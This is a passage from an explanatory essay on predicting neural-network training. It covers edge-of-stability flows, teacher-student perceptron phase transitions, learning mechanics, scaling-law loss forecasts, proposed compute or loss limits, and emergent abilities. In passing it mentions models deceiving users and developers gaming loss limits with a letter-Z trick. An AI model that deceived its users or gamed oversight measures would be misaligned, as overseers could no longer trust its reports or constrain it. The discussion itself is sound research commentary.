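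The new derivation also corrected rod flow, which can now follow the onset of the edge of stability. In a test on three networks with about 30,000 to 157,000 weights, rod flow, edge flow and central flow all stayed more than ten times closer to gradient descent than gradient flow did. The corrected rod flow was the most accurate on two networks, where its error was three to four times smaller than that of the next best method. On the third, a vision transformer, central flow was slightly more accurate.

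These margins come from fairly short runs, and a good match early in a run doesn't guarantee the same accuracy later. In a longer run on one of the networks, the error rose about tenfold when a second direction reached the limit and doubled again when a third did. Even then, both rod flow and central flow were more than ten times as accurate as gradient flow.

### Adaptive optimisers and random batches

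Adaptive optimisers also have an edge of stability. Cohen and colleagues derived a central flow for RMSProp. Oscillation makes the gradients larger, and RMSProp divides its updates by recent gradient sizes, so its steps adjust to the curvature. The push towards flatter regions helps RMSProp because it can take larger steps there. When the researchers removed this push from the equations, the loss fell more slowly. In plain gradient descent, however, the same push makes the loss fall more slowly.

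The unification by Regis and Chewi adds central flows for momentum, Adam and AdamW (Adam with weight decay). For momentum with strength β, in the form that Adam uses, the limit becomes

2(1 + β)/(η(1 − β)).

At the common setting β = 0.9, the sharpness limit with momentum is 38/η, 19 times the limit without momentum. For Adam, the same limit applies to the sharpness adjusted for each weight's step size. This adjusted sharpness stayed within a few percent of 38/η on all three test networks. On one network, rod flow and central flow followed Adam's path about six times more closely than a smooth equation that leaves out the oscillations, and on the other two they followed it 20 to 30 times more closely.

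All of these experiments used the entire training set for every step, and the training sets were small, with at most 5,000 pictures in the side-by-side test. Cohen and colleagues expect the central flow to work for bigger networks, because researchers have seen the edge of stability in them without noticeable differences, but checking this would take too much computation. The theory also doesn't explain how lower sharpness changes what a network learns.

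Training on random batches is harder to predict. Similar oscillations occur, but the push towards flatter regions is stronger, so a sharpness forecast of 2/η may be too high. The random choice of batches also affects where the weights go, so there may be no single smooth path for them to oscillate around. Cohen and colleagues raise the possibility that an equation could still predict the loss curve or the network's outputs, even if none can predict the weights.

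## Describing many weights by a few averages, as statistical mechanics does

Central flow averages the weights over time but still tracks each one. Physicists describe a gas with a few numbers by averaging over its molecules, instead of tracking every molecule's position and speed. The same approach works for some neural networks and can predict sudden changes.

### Why averages over many parts are steady

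The molecules of a gas have very different energies of motion, with a standard deviation of about 82% of the mean. If N molecules move independently, the standard deviation of their average energy is smaller by a factor of √N:

relative fluctuation ≈ 0.82/√N

For 100 molecules, the average energy fluctuates by about 8%. A cubic centimetre of air contains about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ molecules, so its average energy fluctuates by less than two parts in ten billion. Temperature is proportional to this average, so a thermometer gives a steady reading even though nobody can predict the path of a single molecule. Physicists derive the ideal gas law for an infinite number of molecules, but it accurately describes real, finite amounts of gas, as Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) note in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*.

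Averaging works only if the parts are nearly independent. If every pair of parts has a correlation of just 0.01, the standard deviation of the average never falls below a tenth of that of a single part, however many parts there are.

### A student network and its teacher

Physicists apply the same idea to learning in the *teacher-student model*. One network with fixed weights, the teacher, labels random inputs, and a second network, the student, learns from these examples. In the simplest version, both are *perceptrons*, which multiply each input number by a weight, add up the results, and output +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative.

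The student's error depends on one number, the *overlap* R. This is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of weights, if we picture each list as an arrow in a space with one dimension per weight. R is 1 when the arrows point the same way and close to 0 for a student that has learned nothing. The two perceptrons disagree only about inputs that fall between their dividing planes. *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks* therefore gives the share of new inputs that the student gets wrong as

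error = arccos(R)/π.

An overlap of 0.9 means an error of 14%, and an overlap of 0.99 means 4.5%, whether the perceptron has a thousand weights or a million.

The overlap is an average over the weights, so it is steady in a large perceptron. *Finite size scaling of the bayesian perceptron* reports that the variance of the error vanishes as the number of weights grows, so almost every training set of a given size leads to the same error. A forecaster then needs only α, the number of examples per weight. If the teacher's weights follow a bell curve and α is large, the lowest achievable error is about

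error ≈ 0.44/α,

according to *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons* (2020). Ten examples per weight give an error of about 4.4%, and twenty give half that.

### A sudden drop that theory predicts

If every weight must be either +1 or −1, the error can instead drop suddenly to zero, as Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung (1990) found in *Learning from examples in large neural networks*.

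A rough count shows why. Suppose that a student has the wrong sign for a share p of its N weights. Its overlap with the teacher is 1 − 2p, which determines its error ε. It agrees with the teacher on all αN examples with probability (1 − ε)^(αN). There are about e^(N·H(p)) such students, where H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), so the expected number that still fit the data is about

e^(N[H(p) + α ln(1 − ε)]).

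Once α exceeds about 1.45, the bracket is negative for every p above zero, so a large perceptron is very unlikely to have any wrong student left.

The examples rule out the nearly correct students first. In a perceptron with 10,000 weights, a student with one wrong weight misclassifies 0.64% of inputs. The chance that it agrees with the teacher on 12,500 examples is about 2 × 10⁻³⁵, and there are only 10,000 such students. The last students to be ruled out have about 15% of their weights wrong and an error of about 25%. Only the teacher then remains, so the error drops directly from about 25% to zero.

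The threshold of 1.45 is too high because a few unusual training sets leave a huge number of survivors, which inflates the average. For a typical training set, physicists calculated a threshold of about 1.245 using the replica method, which was not mathematically rigorous. According to *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025), exponentially many students fit the data below this threshold, and only the teacher does above it. *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* gave an early rigorous proof that the error reaches zero, but the proof required 2.08 examples per weight. In *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2017), Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues later proved the physicists' formula and put the threshold at about 1.249. With 10,000 weights, the drop should come at roughly 12,500 examples. *Learning curves for the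 multi-class teacher-student perceptron* (2022) finds a similar jump when there are more than two classes.

Above this threshold, the data contain enough information to identify the teacher, but a learning algorithm may need more examples to do so. Barbier and colleagues analysed an efficient algorithm called GAMP, which repeatedly refines its estimate of every weight. In the limit of many weights, a recursion with two numbers predicts GAMP's overlap with the teacher after each step. It predicts that GAMP reaches zero error only above 1.493 examples per weight. Between 1.249 and 1.493, Barbier and colleagues knew of no efficient algorithm that would do better than GAMP, and suspected that none exists.

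The gap is wider for a rule that depends only on the size of the sum, not its sign. Specifying N weights of ±1 takes N bits, and each label provides at most one, so at least N examples are needed. With a suitable cut-off for "large", N examples are just enough in principle, and the best possible error drops from chance level straight to zero. GAMP needs about 1.566 examples per weight. An ordinary neural network with two hidden layers learned the rule only approximately, even with considerably more examples.

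So an abrupt change can be as predictable as a gradual one, at least when we know the distribution of the inputs and the form of the teacher, but we know neither for a language model trained on human writing.

### When a few averages determine their own future

The recursion for GAMP is a *closed description*, meaning a small set of coarse properties whose present values are enough to calculate their future ones. Most sets of coarse properties are not closed. For example, the output of the earlier two-weight network is not, because two such networks with the same output can learn at different speeds. Wang and colleagues prove that, under gradient flow, a set of coarse properties is closed exactly when any two weight settings that give the same values for those properties also give the same rates of change.

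Their main example is a network with one input x and 240 hidden units. Each unit has an input weight w, a constant b and an output weight a, which makes 720 weights in total. The output is the average over all units of

a × max(0, wx + b).

The training inputs are −1, 0 and 1. A unit is active on an input if wx + b is positive there, and the set of inputs on which it is active is its activation pattern. As long as no unit changes its pattern, all units with the same pattern follow the same equations:

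da/dt = pw + qb

dw/dt = pa

db/dt = qa

Here p and q depend only on the pattern and the network's current errors on the three training inputs. It follows that

d(aw)/dt = p(a² + w²) + q(wb).

The average of aw therefore changes at a rate that depends on the averages of a² + w² and wb. The rates for those two also involve the average of ab, whose rate involves the average of a² + b². No other averages appear. The averages of aw and ab also determine the network's outputs, which determine its errors and hence p and q, so the five averages form a closed system.

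The 240 units had three different patterns, so 15 averages replaced 720 weights. Wang and colleagues solved the two sets of equations separately, and the outputs on the training inputs agreed to about 10⁻¹³, close to the computer's precision. A common approximation, which assumes that the outputs always respond to changes in the weights as they did at the start, became less accurate as training went on.

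The calculation starts from one particular network's averages. A forecaster who knows the recipe but not the seed must use the expected starting averages, and each run's averages differ slightly from these. Wang and colleagues measured the resulting errors for networks of 60 to 1,920 hidden units, with 36 seeds at each width. The error in the outputs fell as one over the square root of the width, as fluctuations do in a gas. By this rule, the forecast is about 5.7 times as accurate for the widest networks as for the narrowest.

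A closed description doesn't guarantee accurate long-range forecasts. Lorenz's three equations, a simplified closed description of a layer of fluid, are chaotic. The error bound Wang and colleagues derive also grows exponentially with the length of training, although the errors stayed small in their short experiment.

### What the fifteen averages leave out

The exact agreement holds only while every unit keeps its activation pattern, as all of them did during the experiment. We can't predict from the averages when a unit will switch, because that depends on the unit's own weights. Smooth functions such as GELU and SiLU have no fixed patterns, and Wang and colleagues don't claim that five averages are enough for them.

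More training data would also narrow the gap between the number of averages and the number of weights. For n inputs on a line, up to 2n − 1 patterns are possible in which a unit is active at least once, and each pattern needs five averages. With 73 or more inputs, the averages could outnumber the 720 weights.

The averages also give the network's outputs only for the three training inputs. Wang and colleagues prove that an exact and smooth description of the network's whole function needs at least 480 numbers, two thirds as many as there are weights. This is because a graph of the output against x consists of straight pieces joined at 240 bends, one for each hidden unit, and the weights can vary the position and change of slope of every bend independently.

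The proof doesn't rule out an approximate description that needs far fewer. But accuracy on average, like a low loss, would be weak evidence about rare misbehaviour.

### Learning mechanics

In a paper published in April 2026, Simon and colleagues argue that results like these are early parts of a general theory, which they call *learning mechanics*. They want it to start from the rules of training and predict averages that experiments can check. They do not expect it to give worst-case guarantees or describe every detail of a network.

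They see five kinds of evidence that such a theory is possible:

- Some simplified networks have exact solutions. For example, networks without nonlinear functions tend to learn the strongest patterns in their data first.
- Networks often become simpler to describe in the limit of infinite size.
- Simple empirical laws hold for some coarse properties, including the sharpness at the edge of stability and, through scaling laws, the loss.
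- Researchers can separate the effects of some training settings from one another.
- Networks with different designs or training data often develop similar internal representations.

Studying networks in the limit of infinite width has produced a practical way to choose learning rates. If developers divide a network's output by the square root of its width, each weight barely moves during training when the network is very wide. This makes the mathematics simple, but the network hardly adapts its internal representations to the data. If they divide by the width itself, the weights have to move more and the network learns new representations. Extending this second choice to deeper networks led to a set of rules called μP, under which the best learning rate stays nearly constant as width grows. Developers can therefore find a good learning rate on a small model and use it for a large one.

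Some critics complain that decades of work have produced no theory. Simon and colleagues reply that successful deep learning is fairly recent and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. They concede that a theory of large language models is a long way off, but point out that partial theories such as μP already help. Other critics think the field lacks a theory of data rather than of networks, and Simon and colleagues want both. *thoughts on learning mechanics*, a sympathetic commentary, adds that researchers already know the exact laws that govern each step of training, an advantage physicists lacked.

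Another objection is that a theory of weights is too detailed to capture a model's behaviour, which is what matters. Simon and colleagues respond by comparing learning mechanics to physics, the study of neural networks' internal mechanisms to biology, and the study of their abilities and goals to psychology. This division is reasonable, but it means that learning mechanics alone would not predict whether a model will deceive its users.

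Finally, AI systems might work out the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues think it more likely that human experts will stay involved, and they argue that people need a theory they can understand to oversee AI. The argument about oversight is stronger, because the prediction about experts is a guess about the pace of AI research.

*Quick Paper Review*, a critical response, accepts that there may well be some theory of this kind but doubts that it will be broad or useful. Engineers had told its author that such academic theory had not helped them with large language models, and the review notes that simple models or experiments can also lead to rules like μP. Learning mechanics is also not meant to uncover the algorithm inside any particular network, which an auditor would want to know. A commenter on the review compared this to materials. Almost anything dilute enough behaves like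 a gas, whatever its molecules are, while the force needed to break a piece of metal can depend on the flaws in that piece. In the experiments by Chang and colleagues, a model's average failure rate was more like the behavior of a gas, and the exact prompts on which it failed were more like the breaking point of a piece of metal.

### What survives chaos

AI safety researcher John Wentworth gives a more general argument for why small summaries should exist. *The Telephone Theorem* compares physical systems to the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line.

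1. Each player hears only the previous one, so information about the original message can be lost along the way but never regained.
2. The amount of information can't fall below zero, so it must eventually level off.
3. Once it has levelled off, each player passes on everything that remains. This is possible only if some feature of the message, such as its length, is always the same from one player to the next.

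Suppose the message is a single "yes" or "no" and each player has a 1% chance of passing on the opposite of what they heard. After 100 players, the message has only a 57% chance of being right, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A feature that every player copies perfectly would still be intact.

In a box of gas, the successive messages are the states of all the molecules at successive moments. Chaos amplifies any small uncertainty about the molecules until knowledge of their starting positions is useless for prediction. The total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box do not change, so these few numbers hold everything about the past that still matters for a long-range forecast. (The equations of motion do not destroy the other information. It ends up in decimal places too fine for anyone to measure.)

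Wentworth also describes an exception in which information survives without any single part preserving it. In the example, someone cuts two pieces of string to match the length of an original, then two more to match each of those, and so on. Each cut has an independent error of typical size σ. The errors in the first generation add σ²/2 to the variance of the average length, those in the second add σ²/4, and those in the third add σ²/8. The total never exceeds σ², so the average length always stays close to the original. With only one copy per generation, the typical error would reach 10σ after 100 generations.

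The theorem proves less than the gas example suggests. Jenner, Lang and Chan (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, point out that it doesn't show the surviving summary is small. Wentworth had called the existence of small summaries "basically proven", while acknowledging that their size was still an open question. A commenter on the original post found the mathematics close to a tautology, because it mainly shows that information can't keep being lost forever. The theorem also offers no general way to find the quantities that survive.

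The theorem also describes an infinite limit, whereas most useful summaries work over limited distances and times. The speed of a spinning gear matters to someone standing nearby but not to anyone in another galaxy. Jenner and colleagues show that related definitions depend on the choice of variables. For example, if two particles are always on the same side of a point, their positions share some information, but this shared information can vanish if we describe the pair by its midpoint and separation instead. A defender could reply that physical influences are local, which favours some choices of variables over others. That seems a fair answer for molecules, but it is less clear which variables are natural in a neural network.

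More broadly, Wentworth hopes that people and AI systems will arrive at the same summaries, which would make it easier to understand what an AI system has learned. Jenner and colleagues find this plausible based on examples, but note that no theorem yet supports it.

The argument applies only partly to training. A run ends after a limited number of steps, so information about its early stages can persist, and some of it clearly does. Chang and colleagues, for example, could still identify a model's pretraining run from its refusals after safety training. The information that survives can therefore be complicated and depend on accidents that no one could have known from the training recipe.

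## Forecasting a large model's loss from small training runs

Developers of language models have no formula for the distribution of human writing, so they forecast a large model's loss by training several small models, fitting a curve to their losses, and extending the curve to the size they plan to train. This can work very well when the large model follows the same training recipe as the small ones, but recipes have been changing quickly.

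### A floor and a power law

To measure the loss, a tester looks up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, takes the negative natural logarithm, and averages the results, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. A loss of 2.50 therefore corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−2.5), or about 8%. The usual forecasting formula is

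L(C) = E + A × C^(−b)

where C is the amount of computation used in training. E is a floor that no amount of computation can remove, because even a perfect model can't know exactly what a writer will say next. The second term is the excess above the floor, which shrinks as C grows.

Suppose runs at 1, 10 and 100 units of computation end with losses of 3.70, 3.29 and 2.96. With a floor of 1.7, the excesses are 2.00, 1.59 and 1.26. Each tenfold increase in computation multiplies the excess by about 0.794, so b is 0.1. Two more tenfold increases bring the excess to 0.80, which gives a forecast loss of 2.50 at 10,000 units.

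A forecaster who assumes no floor could instead draw a power law through the first and last runs. The loss itself then falls to 0.8 times its previous value with each hundredfold increase, and the forecast is 2.37.

| Computation | Measured loss | Curve with a floor of 1.7 | Curve with no floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.70 | 3.70 | 3.70 |
| 10 | 3.29 | 3.29 | 3.31 |
| 100 | 2.96 | 2.96 | 2.96 |
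| 10,000 | | 2.50 | 2.37 |
| 1,000,000 | | 2.20 | 1.89 |

The two curves differ by only 0.02 in the range of the small runs, not much more than the differences of about 0.01 that Chang and colleagues saw between reruns of one model. The floor is especially hard to estimate. An exact fit to the three rounded losses gives a floor of 1.60 and a forecast of 2.48. Changing the middle loss from 3.29 to 3.30 would lower the floor to 1.03 but the forecast only to 2.43.

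Developers also have to decide how to divide the computation between a larger model and more training data. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used formula for this:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. Computation is roughly proportional to N × D, so with a fixed amount of computation, a larger model must be trained on less data. If the developer always divides the computation between N and D to minimize loss, this formula reduces to the simpler one, with b = αβ/(α + β). For example, α = β = 0.2 gives b = 0.1, the value in the table.

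### GPT-4 and Chinchilla

The best-known such forecast is for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*, the company fitted a power law plus a constant to the losses of models trained by the same method with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results, and the final loss was very close to the prediction. OpenAI measured the loss on its own internal code, which was not in the training data. The result is impressive, but one published success can't show how often such forecasts fail, and companies have little reason to publish failures.

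Researchers took longer to settle how best to divide computation between weights and data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers with more computation should enlarge the model much faster than the dataset. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in 2022 that the two should grow at the same rate. They trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it outperformed a model four times its size trained with about the same computation. Lourie and colleagues report that later work traced the disagreement to details that matter most in small models, such as which weights to count and how gradually to raise the learning rate at the start of training.

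Hoffmann and colleagues' own formula also needed correcting. They had published

L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28.

In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the data from the paper's graphs and found that this formula fitted them poorly. Its margins of error were also implausibly narrow, since such precision would have required over 600,000 training runs and the team had probably done fewer than 500. The new fit was

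L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366.

For Chinchilla, the formulas give similar losses of 1.94 and 1.98. They differ more on how much further scaling could lower the loss, which is at most 0.25 under the first formula and 0.16 under the second. Under the first, 1% more data would have lowered Chinchilla's loss about one and a half times as much as 1% more weights, so a smaller model trained on more data would have been better. Under the second, the two effects are nearly equal, which agrees with the other two methods that Hoffmann and colleagues used. A formula can therefore predict the loss well near the data it was fitted to and still be misleading about the lowest achievable loss or the best balance between model size and data.

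### Loss curves that coincide

Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, found that the shape of the whole loss curve is predictable, not just the final loss. They trained models of different sizes, each for the length of time that made the best use of its computation. They then subtracted the estimated floor from each loss curve, divided the result by its final value, and plotted it against the fraction of training completed. The rescaled curves lay almost exactly on top of one another.

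If the learning rate stayed constant, the remaining differences between models were about as large as those between seeds of one model. If it fell to zero by the end, they were smaller than the differences between seeds, in some cases for the entire second half of training. Qiu and colleagues call this *supercollapse*. They saw it in three settings:

- language-model-style networks with 10 million to 80 million weights that learned to predict small pictures piece by piece
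- networks of the same type that learned to predict the next move in chess games
- simpler seven-layer networks that learned an artificial mathematical function

Their explanation begins with the formula for N and D. At the best division of computation, the excess due to limited data and the excess due to limited size keep a fixed ratio at the end of training, whatever the size of the model. When α = β, the two are equal. After a fraction x of the training, the data term is x^(−β) times its final value and the size term is unchanged, so the rescaled excess is

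(x^(−β) + 1)/2.

The number of weights cancels out, so with β = 0.2, every model's excess halfway through training is 1.07 times its final value. The planned model at 10,000 units should then have a loss of about 2.56 at the halfway point.

This calculation applies only to a constant learning rate. When the rate varies, noise from random batches also adds to the loss by an amount that depends on the current rate. Qiu and colleagues found that this noise, relative to the excess loss, depends almost entirely on the fraction of training completed. A change in the learning-rate schedule therefore changes the shape of the loss curves in the same way for small and large models. With one fitted constant, their noise model predicted the loss curves for several schedules, model sizes and training lengths.

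Curves of different models can match more closely than those from repeated runs of one model because each curve is divided by its own final excess. If a run's excess is 1% above average near the end of training, it will probably also finish about 1% above average, so the division cancels most of the deviation. Noise that enters after that point remains, but a falling learning rate makes it small. Supercollapse alone can't predict the final loss, because the division requires knowing that loss already. A developer must either predict it from the scaling law or wait until partway through the run and infer it from the shape of the curve.

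The collapse fails if the developer scales the recipe badly. In the artificial task, Qiu and colleagues kept the same learning rate for all widths instead of following μP, and the curves separated even among small models whose final losses were nearly identical. In the chess task, the best training length grew roughly in proportion to the number of weights. The curves separated again when the researchers lengthened training faster than this, giving a tenfold larger model about 16 times as much data instead of 10.5 times. A developer could therefore use the rescaled curves to notice a badly chosen setting before it raises the final loss much, although an incorrect estimate of the floor also separates the curves. Qiu and colleagues describe their experiments as a proof of concept, and their theory assumes the power laws instead of explaining them.

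### Small runs need careful tuning

Keeping the recipe fixed is hard because the best learning rate and other settings change with model size. Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million weights and tested them on a model with 268 million. When they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, no scaling law was visible. With 64 the law was clear but imprecise, and only with 256 was it accurate.

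Small models were the hardest to tune. At 4 million weights, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A team that tries the same few settings at every size will therefore tend to overestimate the best achievable loss most for its smallest models. In the worked example, raising the first loss from 3.70 to 3.75 raises the floor from an exact fit from 1.60 to 2.12 and the forecast from 2.48 to 2.55. Lourie and colleagues conclude that scaling laws exist in very small models, but that extrapolating from such models compounds small errors. They consider small runs more reliable for choosing between designs, such as where to place a network's normalisation layers, than for predicting an exact loss.

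### When the recipe changes

A scaling law can't predict results for a recipe that its runs didn't use. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how much recipes improved between 2019 and 2025. They trained small models with different combinations of each year's public designs and public datasets. At a budget of 10¹⁹ operations, the newer data had the same effect as using 12 times as much computation, and the newer designs had the same effect as using 3.7 times as much. The two effects were mostly independent, so together they were equivalent to about 44 times as much computation.

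Patel and Han had to compare the models by their answers to test questions because losses are hard to compare when the training data differs. A model can have a low loss on a text simply because its training data resembled that text. The factor of 12 may also be too high for large models. Small models have little capacity and benefit greatly from careful filtering, while large ones may learn more from a bigger dataset of lower average quality.

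If an improvement acts like extra computation by the same factor at every size, a forecaster can shift the old curve. But some improvements matter more at larger sizes. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites the transformer, the design behind current language models, whose advantage over the older LSTM networks grows with scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that such improvements can do harm in small runs. In the worked example, a new recipe might have losses of 3.90, 3.37 and 2.97 in the three small runs, all higher than the old recipe's. If its floor is still 1.7 and its excess shrinks with an exponent of 0.12 instead of 0.1, its loss at 10,000 units is 2.43, compared with 2.50 for the old recipe. A developer who compared only the losses from the small runs would reject the recipe that does better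 at 10,000 units.

Kaplan, who led the 2020 study and is now chief science officer of Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new records, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Someone who knew only how much computation Anthropic used would therefore have missed the main source of improvement.

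Extrapolating a trend in loss over time can be misleading, as OpenAI's models show. In November 2026 the company published the losses of 13 models on a fixed set of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the independent evaluator METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Extending the old trend by nine months would have predicted a fall of less than 0.02, while the new rate gives about 0.12. This doesn't contradict the scaling law, which relates loss to computation, not to time. As Raschka points out, the chart doesn't show how much computation each model used, so outsiders can't tell how much of the acceleration came from larger runs and how much from better training recipes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure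 of Intelligence*, doubts but doesn't rule out a suspicion that the acceleration is an artefact of measuring loss on a small test set.

### Forecasting an unknown recipe

A developer with a new recipe can repeat the small runs and fit a new curve. Outsiders usually can't, because companies keep their recipes secret. Even METR, which had access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, saying it could help other developers advance faster.

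An outsider therefore has to estimate how fast recipes improve, and the estimates vary widely. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year. An earlier estimate for 2012 to 2023 was threefold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16-fold to 60-fold by comparing each earlier model with the later model that matched it using the least computation. A commenter on the essay objected that the high figures depend on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers used huge amounts of computation to make up for inefficient methods.

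The table applies these rates to a run of 10,000 units one year after the small runs. It assumes that better recipes act like extra computation and leave the floor and exponent unchanged.

| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Forecast loss at 10,000 units |
|---|---|
| None (the recipe stays fixed) | 2.50 |
| 3-fold | 2.41 |
| 6-fold | 2.37 |
| 16-fold | 2.30 |
| 60-fold | 2.23 |

The spread of 0.27 is far larger than the expected error of a well-tuned fit under a fixed recipe. It is only a rough guide, because the rates come from capability tests rather than loss, and MIRI's rates also include gains from post-training.

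This uncertainty matters for proposals to slow AI development. A legal limit on computation would allow more capable models every year as recipes improved. Pachocki (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026) argues that developers should use loss as a shared measure, and proposes limits they would not cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. Such a limit would apply regardless of how a developer reached a given loss.

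The losses of different companies' models are not directly comparable, however. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, observes that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers the loss per token. If two models assign the same probability to a passage, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,400, their losses per token could be 0.70 and 0.50 even though they predict the text equally well. Measuring the loss per character of a shared text would remove this problem. Deliberate manipulation is harder to prevent. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model that never produces the letter Z would have an infinite loss on ordinary text, yet could still be extremely capable. They expect auditors to catch such an obvious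 trick but worry about subtler ones. They still support the proposal as one part of a larger set of limits.

The loss after pretraining also doesn't reflect the effects of post-training. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, because post-training had improved. Even a perfect forecast of the loss isn't enough to predict which skills a model will have. Pachocki expects important new capabilities when OpenAI's loss on its test code reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

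## Abilities that appear abruptly as models grow

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that loss falls smoothly as language models grow, while performance on some tasks stays near zero across a wide range of sizes and then improves suddenly. The three main explanations are all-or-nothing scoring, a minimum model size for learning the task, and chance. Each is partly right, and they have different consequences for forecasting.

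### Smooth loss and sudden skills

A model's overall loss can fall smoothly while a single ability appears abruptly, because the loss is an average over every kind of text. Ganguli and colleagues compare the loss to a seasonal average and a single skill to one day's weather. Suppose answers to addition problems make up one token in 100,000, and the loss on those tokens falls from 2.3 to 0.1 as a model learns to add. The overall loss then falls by only 0.000022, far too little to notice when reruns of the same model can differ by 0.01.

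*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, but researchers mostly use the term for abilities that appear suddenly. The table gives some early examples from these two papers. GPT-3 is a model from OpenAI, Gopher is from DeepMind and PaLM from Google. MMLU is a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, each with four options.

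| Skill | Smaller models | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Adding three-digit numbers (GPT-3) | Under 1% correct below 6 billion weights, 8% at 13 billion | 80% at 175 billion |
| MMLU exam questions (Gopher) | Under 30% below 6 billion weights | 60% at 280 billion |
| Writing programs (Google models) | 6% at 68 billion weights | 13% at 138 billion |
| Judging whether a word means the same in two sentences (GPT-3, then PaLM) | No better than chance at 175 billion weights | Above chance at 540 billion |

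The last example shows how easily people can misread a failure. GPT-3's developers suspected that its design or training objective had caused the failure, and suggested trying a different kind of model. PaLM later succeeded with the same basic design at a larger size.

### All-or-nothing scoring

Many tests give no credit for a partly correct answer. If an answer has ten tokens and a model gets each one right independently with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. A per-token accuracy of 0.80 gives a score of 11%, 0.90 gives 35%, and 0.99 gives 90%. The score rises about eightfold while per-token accuracy rises by less than a quarter.

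In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that scoring of this kind makes improvement look sudden. When they rescored arithmetic answers by counting how many tokens someone would have to add, delete or change to correct them, the improvement looked gradual. The addition results in the table fit this argument. If errors in a three-digit answer were independent, success rates of 1%, 8% and 80% would mean that the models got 22%, 43% and 93% of the digits right. The rise from 43% to 93% is still large, but it took a 13-fold increase in model size.

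Schaeffer went too far in telling Stanford HAI, a research institute, that emergent abilities are a mirage that exists only because of the choice of metric. Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring can make steady progress look sudden. But they also observed jumps on tasks where a model only has to pick one option, so errors can't accumulate over a long answer.

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions still involves a threshold, because a model gets no credit until it gives the right option the highest probability. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, therefore measured the probability of the right option on MMLU and on a similar set of Chinese exam questions. That probability also stayed at chance level for a long stretch of training before it began to rise. A review, *Understanding AI from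 the Inside* (2026), also concludes that the choice of metric explains some sudden jumps but not all of them.

Even where scoring explains a jump, the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters. A program with one wrong line in ten may not run at all. A forecaster would also need to choose the right smooth measure before the jump, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes in an explainer that researchers devised the existing measures only after the jumps. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) raises the same concern, calling it possible hindsight bias. CSET cites an experiment in which teams spent hundreds of hours planning biological attacks, some of them with a language model's help. It is hard to think of a smooth measure that would predict when models become useful for such planning.

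### A minimum size or a minimum loss

Some skills seem to require a network of a certain size. Wei and colleagues suggest that a problem with many sequential steps may need at least about as many layers, and that answering factual questions requires enough weights to store the facts. Performance can also, in principle, improve suddenly at a threshold, as in the perceptron whose error drops from about 25% to zero.

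For large language models, however, the size at which a skill appears is not fixed. LLaMA-13B, a later model with 13 billion weights, beat the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 on MMLU, which Du and colleagues attribute to more training data and better filtering. Other researchers have made skills appear in smaller models by fine-tuning the models on the relevant task. Those models evidently had enough capacity, but their original training text contained too few examples.

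Du and colleagues proposed that these abilities appear when a model's loss falls below a threshold, rather than when the model reaches a certain size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights on the same text and tested them repeatedly during training on 12 sets of questions. On eight sets, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which contained exam questions and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, all three models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, after which their scores climbed gradually.

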